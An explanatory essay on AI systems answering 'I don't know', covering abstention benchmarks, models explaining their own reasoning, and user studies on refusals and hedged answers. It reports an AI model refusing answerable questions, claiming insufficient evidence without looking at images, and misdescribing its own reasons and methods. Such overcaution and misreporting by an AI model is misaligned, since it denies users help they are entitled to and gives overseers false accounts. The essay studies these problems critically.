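A system can avoid every false answer by never answering. Bang, Ji and colleagues (2025), in *HalluLens*, asked 13 models short factual questions drawn from Wikipedia. Llama-3.1-405B gave the smallest share of wrong answers when it answered, 26.84 per cent, but it declined 56.77 per cent of the questions. GPT-4o declined only 4.13 per cent and was wrong on 45.15 per cent of the rest. Applying Kalai and colleagues' penalties to these results gives the following scores:

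| Per 100 questions | Llama-3.1-405B | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 32 | 53 |
| Wrong | 12 | 43 |
| Declined | 57 | 4 |
| Score if a wrong answer costs nothing | 32 | 53 |
| Score if it costs 1 point | 20 | 9 |
| Score if it costs 3 points | −3 | −77 |

GPT-4o is the better model when wrong answers carry no penalty, as in a pub quiz. Llama is better once a wrong answer loses more than about two thirds of what a right one earns, and if it loses 3 points, users would do better with neither model. Bang and colleagues count every refusal as false because the models were presumably trained on Wikipedia. This is a little harsh, because a model may not have retained a fact from its training, and "I don't know" is then true.

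Current leading models differ just as widely. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* tests models on difficult factual questions, adding a point for each right answer and subtracting one for each wrong answer. Claude Fable 5.1 gets the most right, 68 per cent, and has a net score of 46, so it must get about 22 per cent wrong. Gemini 4 Carbon leads with a net score of 54. It gives a wrong answer to only 11 per cent of the questions it doesn't get right, which works out at about 59 per cent of all questions right, 5 per cent wrong and 37 per cent declined or partly answered. Gemini therefore ranks first despite getting fewer questions right, because it guesses less. When Artificial Analysis (2025) introduced the test, the best models scored only slightly above zero. The new version has dropped the easiest questions, which makes the improvement more impressive.

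Other recent tests found models that now decline too readily. *FinCutBench* (2026) put 1,800 multiple-choice questions about finance in 2026 to five models. GPT-6 Astra got 53.8 per cent right when it had to choose an answer. When it could also answer "I don't know", it did so 96.4 per cent of the time. It was right on 98.4 per cent of the few questions it did answer, but its overall accuracy fell to 3.5 per cent. By the same scoring as before, declining this often scores better than always answering only if a wrong answer loses more than about 1.1 points. A trader might accept that caution, but a student revising for an exam would want the model to guess.

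In *EarthRecord* (2026), models could look up satellite images to answer questions about changes in land. On questions that required recognising something, GPT-6 Astra reported insufficient evidence in 38.8 per cent of its attempts, mostly without opening an image. It declined 25 questions in all three attempts, and Claude Opus 5.5 answered 12 of those correctly every time. GPT-6 Astra's reply implied that nobody could answer from the evidence, although it had not looked at most of it.

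How often a model abstains is also a poor guide to whether it abstains on the right questions. Wilcox, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Arctic Questions, Missing Answers*, gave eight current models 194 multiple-choice questions with an option to abstain, then replaced the right answer with a wrong one and asked again. With the right answer present, abstention rates ranged from 0 to 63 per cent across the models. Removing it raised abstention by only 5 percentage points on average. The small rise is partly excusable, because each question came from a particular research paper that a model may not know, and a model that doesn't know the right answer can't notice that it is missing. But a model that didn't know the answer should have abstained both times, and some of the eight almost never abstained.

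### "I don't know why I said that"

Suppose a loan officer asks the model why it advised refusing the applicant, and it replies, "I don't know why I said that." That answer is probably accurate. The model has no record of which past loans shaped its judgement, and experiments have repeatedly found models making up reasons. Claude 3.5 Haiku said it had carried the one when adding 36 and 59, but it had used another method, so "I don't know how I got 95" would have been closer to the truth. Admitting this also does less harm than giving a false reason, which could lead the applicant to fix the wrong problem.

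However, if the system replies "I don't know", the officer can't check its reasons and the applicant can't contest them. The reply also withholds useful information, since Mayne and colleagues found that every model's explanations helped to predict its other answers. Sometimes it would be evasive, for example if the model had just changed its advice after the officer objected. A bank might even prefer a system that answers "I don't know" to one that mentions postcodes, though US lending law would still require the bank to name the factors behind a refusal. If a model gives the same reply to every "why?", users learn nothing from it about any particular answer.

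These objections count against stopping at "I don't know why", but not against including it. A fuller reply, invented here for the loan, might go like this:

- **What it can check:** "The file shows that repayments would take half her income. I ran the application ten times with 3,000 dollars less debt, and I advised lending in nine of them. With the original figure I advised refusal every time."
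- **What it infers:** "So her debts made a difference. The size of the repayments probably did too, but I'm guessing that because lenders usually care about it."
- **What it cannot know:** "I can't tell whether something else in the file, such as her postcode, also influenced me, or which past loans shaped my judgement."

The first part is honest only if the system ran those applications, and the guess about repayments deserves no more weight than an outsider's. The last part gives her something to test next, because the bank can change the postcode and run the system again. It also does not say that the model has no access at all to its own workings, a claim researchers have not established.

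The abstention tests described above do not measure how often models admit that they don't know why they gave an answer. Their questions cover topics such as birthdays, finance and Arctic research, and no category in *AbstentionBench* covers a model's own reasons. Counting these admissions would not be enough anyway, because a model could learn to make them automatically, as it can with apologies.

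Researchers could learn more by planting a cause, as Hao and colleagues did with the sentence about Einstein, and then asking the model why it answered as it did. They would separately count replies that named the planted cause, named something else or admitted not knowing. Kalai and colleagues' penalties would work here too. If a true reason earned 1 point, a false one lost 3 and an admission scored 0, a model would gain on average by naming a cause only when it was more than 75 per cent likely to be right. Like other rewards for true explanations, though, these penalties work only where researchers know the real cause.

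## How do people respond to "I don't know"?

"I don't know" may be the right response from an AI system, but it leaves the person who asked without an answer. Researchers have tested how people react when a system declines to answer or expresses doubt, and whether people still admit that they don't know something when an AI system offers them an answer.

### False answers please people more than none

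Nahar and colleagues asked 599 people in the United States to each rate 18 exchanges in which an AI system was asked everyday questions, such as whether tap water is safe to drink. For each question, the researchers had prepared a correct answer, a false answer and a refusal, and each participant saw one of the three. The system never declined to answer in one group. In the other groups it declined two or four of the 18 questions, either without giving a reason or with a short explanation that it had not found enough relevant information or had found conflicting information. In every group, half of the remaining answers were correct and half were false.

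| How often the system declined | Satisfaction with correct answers (out of 5) | With false answers | With refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 3.78 | 2.97 | – |
| Twice, no reason | 3.75 | 2.98 | 1.23 |
| Twice, with a reason | 3.77 | 2.99 | 1.91 |
| Four times, no reason | 3.75 | 3.03 | 1.24 |
| Four times, with a reason | 3.78 | 3.09 | 1.41 |

People rated the accuracy of correct answers at about 3.9 out of 5 and that of false answers at about 3.1. Yet they were 1.1 to 1.8 points more satisfied with a false answer than with a refusal.

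The participants had not been told which answers were false, and a rating of 3.1 suggests that they were unsure, not that they knowingly preferred a falsehood. They also had to rate their satisfaction with "the AI's answer", which makes a low score almost inevitable when there is no answer. Although they disliked the individual refusals, they seem to have approved of refusing as a policy. At the end, they mostly agreed that refusing is more ethical than risking false information (4.1 out of 5), and they were neutral about whether they would rather have some answer than none (3.0).

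The ratings could still mislead a developer, because the system that never declined gave the most false answers but had the highest average satisfaction. Its average over all 18 exchanges was 3.38, compared with 3.21 when the system declined twice with a reason, a small difference that only just reached statistical significance. The figures in the table imply an average of about 2.9 when it declined four times without a reason.

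### When a reason for declining helps

Giving a reason raised satisfaction with a refusal by 0.68 points when the system declined twice. When it declined four times, the gain was only 0.18 points and could be due to chance. Nahar and colleagues conclude that a reason can make an occasional refusal more acceptable but cannot make up for frequent ones. Repetition may also have made the reasons less convincing, since people who saw four refusals read each of the two reasons twice, while those who saw two refusals read each reason once.

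The researchers chose which reason to attach to each question, so people could not learn from a reason why a model had declined to answer. They were still pleased to get one, as people can be with an empty explanation.

A model's own reason for declining to answer may be wrong too. *LLM Abstention Can Be a Prompt Artifact, in Addition to Genuine Uncertainty* (2025) took questions on which models had chosen "Unknown" and put them to the models again without that option. The models were then right about 66 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for random guessing. But when asked why they had abstained, in 94.6 to 100 per cent of cases they called the question unanswerable.

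The paper concludes that the models could answer but chose not to. That is only partly true, since a model that knew a third of the answers and guessed the rest would score about 67 per cent. "I don't know" would then have been a fair reply to most of the questions, but "nobody can know" would have been a bad reason to give, because a user who believes that a question has no answer may stop looking for one.

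### People who dislike uncertainty

Some people want a definite answer more than others do. Psychologists call this the need for cognitive closure, and Nahar and colleagues measured it with six statements such as "I don't like situations that are uncertain." The gap between satisfaction with answers and with refusals was about 1.9 or 2.0 points whether the need was low, average or high, although the researchers had expected people with a high need to be especially dissatisfied with refusals.

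The difference appeared when people rated the system as a whole, on qualities such as competence and trustworthiness. People with a high need for closure rated the system that never declined to answer 0.41 points higher than the ones that did. People with a low need for closure rated it 0.24 points lower, though that difference could be due to chance. Across all participants, the five groups' ratings did not differ significantly.

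People with a high need for closure were also slightly worse at telling correct answers from false ones. They rated correct answers 0.72 points more accurate than false ones, compared with a difference of 0.93 points for people with a low need. So if a developer removed refusals because people with a high need for closure dislike them most, those users would get more false answers and be slightly less likely than others to notice them.

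Participants did not give the system's other answers more credit when it sometimes declined, as they might have if declining had made it seem more careful. Ratings of accuracy were about the same in all five groups, and so were ratings of how confident the system seemed in its answers. The participants were right not to give extra credit, because half the answers were false in every group. If a real system declined the questions it was likely to get wrong, the answers it did give would be more accurate on average, but the experiment cannot show whether people would notice.

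### "I'm not sure, but..."

A system can also answer while saying that it is unsure. *I'm Not Sure, But*, an earlier experiment by Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024), tested this on 404 people who answered eight yes-or-no medical questions. Most had help from an imaginary search engine that was right half the time. For some of these people, half of its answers began with personal doubt, such as "I'm not sure, but it seems to me", and for others with impersonal doubt, such as "It's not clear, but it seems like". Everyone could search the web.

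| What people saw | Agreed with the system | Final answer right | Wish to use the system (out of 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers with no doubt | 81% | 64% | 3.25 |
| Personal doubt on half the answers | 75% | 73% | 2.91 |
| Impersonal doubt on half the answers | 78% | 68% | 3.36 |
| No AI system | 58% | 74% | – |

(The 58 per cent in the last row is how often people reached the system's answer without having seen it.)

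The researchers chose at random which answers expressed doubt, so the doubt did not indicate which answers were wrong. It helped people by making them more careful. In the group that saw personal doubt, people reported searching the web for 34 per cent of the answers that expressed doubt and 23 per cent of the others. A system that expressed doubt more often when it was wrong might help them more.

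Only the personal wording made a statistically significant difference to agreement and accuracy, compared with answers that expressed no doubt. This is weak evidence that "I" works better than "it", because the two wordings did not differ significantly on either measure. Impersonal doubt also clearly lowered agreement with the particular answers that contained it, from 85 to 71 per cent. The personal wording made people less keen to use the system, and one participant complained that it was "very non-committal".

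People without an AI system did as well as any other group. They searched the web for 93 per cent of the questions, compared with 19 per cent for people who saw AI answers that expressed no doubt. In this experiment, the expressions of doubt mostly offset harm caused by an unreliable system.

### Declining some questions and being heard on others

Later work has studied what people do when an AI system gives no answer, rather than how they respond to doubtful answers or what they think of a refusal. Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues (2026), in *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance*, gave people eight decisions about personal finance, such as choosing a credit card or planning for retirement. Each had two good options and two or three poor ones. Participants chose an option, saw the AI system's response and could then change their minds. They got no feedback on which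 choices were right. The analysis covered 455 people.

The experiment worked like this:

1. The researchers told one group that the system would advise on every decision, and the other that it would advise only when its input was likely to be useful.
2. On the first two decisions, both groups received advice.
3. On two of the next four, chosen at random, the second group saw only "No advice available." The first group saw a recommendation to take the other good option.
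4. On the last two decisions, the system advised everyone to take a good option that they had not chosen.

The main measure was how often people accepted this final advice. Among the 115 people who rated their own financial skill highest, 38.2 per cent accepted it if the system had always advised, and 53.3 per cent if it had sometimes abstained. Among the other 340, the figures were 73.4 and 68.1 per cent, a difference small enough to be due to chance. The difference between the two groups' reactions was statistically significant. It depended on how skilled people thought they were, and their actual accuracy on the tasks did not predict their reactions.

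All the advice in this experiment was sound, and the system chose at random in step 3 which advice to withhold. Neither the difficulty of the unanswered questions nor the better quality of the remaining advice can therefore explain how people reacted. The same design makes the result limited evidence of how people would respond to a system that abstains for good reasons. The participants had also been told, falsely, that the silences meant something.

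Wolczynski and colleagues think the explanation is the effort of weighing advice. A woman who is confident about pensions has to compare each recommendation with her own view and decide whether to give way. After several rounds she may stop comparing, and a few silences give her a rest. Someone who feels lost has no firm view to defend, so a silence just leaves him with less help.

Some of the results fit this well. The self-rated experts reported less mental effort when the system sometimes abstained (2.1 out of 5, compared with 2.6), while the others reported the same effort either way. The change over time fits too. When the experts' first choice was poor, acceptance fell from 57 to 41 per cent among those who always received advice, but rose from 61 to 67 per cent among those for whom the system sometimes abstained. Abstention therefore seems to have prevented a decline in acceptance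 rather than made the experts more receptive, though these figures rest on only 182 answers.

But the measured effort explains little of the effect. The researchers estimate that it raised the experts' acceptance by 2.3 percentage points, out of a total of about 15. They report that almost no effect of abstention remained after they accounted for effort, but their model assumed that any remaining effect would be the same for both groups. A rise in acceptance among the experts and a fall among the others would largely cancel out. People also rated their effort after all the decisions, so those who had accepted the advice may have remembered the task as easier.

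Another possibility is that the people who always received advice were irritated, because on two decisions the system told even those who had chosen well to switch to an option that was no better. The researchers checked for this and found that experts who had met more disagreement were no less likely to accept the final advice. That is evidence against irritation, but the comparison covered only part of a group of 115 and could easily have missed an effect.

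### A research assistant that declines at work

People in these experiments answered questions that somebody else had chosen, whereas *Learning from AVA* (Karnatak, Chatila and colleagues, 2026) studied people with questions of their own. AVA is an AI research assistant that answers from a library of World Bank reports and cites the page that supports each claim. If the reports don't support an answer, it says it doesn't know, briefly explains why and suggests other ways to ask. More than 2,200 people in 116 countries took part in the trial, and the researchers interviewed 20 users.

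The interviewees reacted to these replies in very different ways:

- Some rephrased. One said that he kept rewording a question until he got results.
- Some valued the honesty. A researcher called "I don't know" half the answer he was looking for, because it pointed to a gap in the evidence.
- Some lost patience. One said that if AVA kept giving that reply, "I'm just going to go and use Google."
- Others minded the manner more than the missing answer. One found "I don't know" rude and would have preferred a question such as "do you mean?"

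Rephrasing makes sense when AVA has missed a relevant report, since different words may find it. If the library has nothing on the subject, continuing to rephrase is riskier, because the user may eventually find a wording that gets a weak answer past AVA's checks. He can check whether this has happened by opening the page citations.

How often people received these replies depended on the size of the library. With about 50 reports, AVA declined to answer between 40 and 70 per cent of questions. After the team expanded the library to more than 4,000 reports in July 2025, it declined fewer than 10 per cent. Adding more reports might therefore resolve most of the complaints.

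Twenty interviews cannot show how common each reaction was, and people who agree to talk about a tool for 45 minutes or more probably like it better than those who left. About 73 per cent of all users came for only one session. Comparing the return rates of people whose first question AVA answered and people whose first question it declined would better show how much abstaining discourages people from coming back.

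One interviewee inferred from AVA's refusals that it never makes things up. The refusals don't show this, because a system can decline to answer some questions and still make up answers to others, as Llama-3.1-405B did in *HalluLens*.

### When people stop saying it themselves

An AI system that always gives an answer may also affect whether its users admit they don't know something. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) reports five experiments with 3,132 people. Participants were asked six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*, and could decline to answer any of them. Some could see answers from a language model. The researchers had chosen questions that this model nearly always got wrong.

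In the last three experiments, some participants earned 10 cents for each right answer, lost 10 cents for each wrong one and got nothing for declining. In the fifth, the AI answer appeared without anyone asking for it.

| Experiment | Declined without AI | Declined with AI |
|---|---|---|
| 1: answers from the live model | 36% | 6% |
| 2: the model's stored answers | 44% | 3% |
| 3: no money at stake | 17% | 1% |
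| 3: money at stake | 21% | 2% |
| 4: no money at stake | 32% | 2% |
| 4: money at stake | 41% | 8% |
| 5: no money at stake | 35% | 1% |
| 5: money at stake | 39% | 7% |

With no money at stake, people without AI answered 27.5 per cent of the questions correctly, and people with AI answered 9.2 per cent correctly. Their average confidence, measured only in the third experiment, was 29.6 out of 100 without AI and 75.9 with it.

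Financial incentives helped a little. People asked for the AI answer less often and were right more often, but they still declined to answer far less often than people without AI. In the fourth experiment, the reported rates imply that people lost an average of about 3 cents over the six questions without AI and 36 cents with it.

The drop in "I don't know" answers is very large and appeared every time, though its meaning is less clear. Marcoccia and colleagues argue that sensible reliance on a good tool cannot explain it, because the advice was usually wrong. But the participants did not know that. They had a fluent answer to the sort of question chatbots often get right, and newer models got most of these questions right in many of the researchers' checks. The same drop would have been welcome if the advice had been good, a case the researchers acknowledge they have not tested.

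They also suggest that a ready answer lowers the certainty people require before they commit themselves. The figures are consistent with a simpler explanation. Under the payment rule, an answer is worth giving if it is more than 50 per cent likely to be right. People with AI and money at stake were mistaken to believe the AI answer, but they were 73.5 per cent confident on average, so answering was reasonable given what they believed.

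Some replies counted as declining were blank or random typing. A bored participant with an AI answer on the screen can copy it instead, so part of the drop may be a change in how people skip a question.

These experiments used AI to supply wrong answers, so the results don't show how people respond when the system says "I don't know". Repeating the experiments with a model that declined questions it couldn't answer would show whether people also decline to answer or just guess.

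### Why the results differ

The results differ partly because the researchers measured different things. In the experiment by Nahar and colleagues, people rated individual refusals very low, but their opinion of the whole system hardly changed. In the 2024 experiment, people were less willing to use the system when it expressed personal doubt. That system hedged on half its answers, while refusals in the experiment by Nahar and colleagues never exceeded 22 per cent, so frequency may explain the difference as well as wording does.

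How people respond also depends on the task. In the finance experiment, people had already made a choice when the system declined, so they lost only a second opinion, whereas the people who asked whether tap water is safe were left without an answer.

Averages can hide differences between participants. In the finance experiment, a rise of 15.1 points among a quarter of the participants and a fall of 5.3 among the others almost exactly cancelled out. Nahar and colleagues also found no average effect on opinions of the system, but their participants' responses differed by need for closure. The two results may therefore be more consistent than they seem. But confidence in one's own skill is not the same as tolerance for uncertainty, and a study would have to measure both to find out which matters.

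The effect of stakes is harder to assess, because only Marcoccia and colleagues varied them. Money made their participants somewhat more willing to decline to answer, which suggests that people might also forgive a system's refusals more readily when a false answer would harm them. The interviews about AVA offer mixed support. Many people who used it for serious work were glad that it did not guess, but the man who threatened to go to Google also used it for serious work.

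### Declining to explain

All of these studies concern a system that withholds an answer or expresses doubt about it. A loan officer who asks why the system advised refusing a loan, and is told "I don't know what led me to that advice," is in a different position from the people in those studies, because she still has the advice and it may be good.

The main risk is that when a system says "I don't know" about its reasons, the user will think it doubts its answer. A system can be right nine times out of ten and still be unable to explain how it reaches its answers. If people respond to "I don't know" as they did to "I'm not sure, but...", they will rely less on the system's advice, including when it is right.

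An experiment could test this. Researchers would build a lending system that goes mostly by debts but refuses some applicants because of their postcode, so that they know the real cause of each decision. Participants would judge applications with its advice, ask why, and get one of these replies:

- no explanation;
- a plausible but false reason, such as low income;
- a plain admission that the system does not know what produced its advice;
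- the same admission, with the result of running the application again under a different postcode.

The researchers would count how often people accepted right and wrong advice, and whether they noticed the postcode. They would ask people separately how likely the advice was to be right and how well the system could explain it, to see whether people confuse the two. They would also measure satisfaction separately, since the false reason might well satisfy people most.

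In one version, the system would say "I don't know" at random, as in the finance experiment, to isolate people's reaction to the words. In another, it would say so only when it could not identify the cause, to show whether people can use the admission as information. The number of admissions should also vary, because people may find the reply honest the first time but take it as an excuse by the fourth.

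Other participants could play the applicants and choose one thing to change before applying again. Comparing the results of those who heard the false reason with the results of those who heard "I don't know" would show how much the false reason harmed applicants, which satisfaction ratings could not show.
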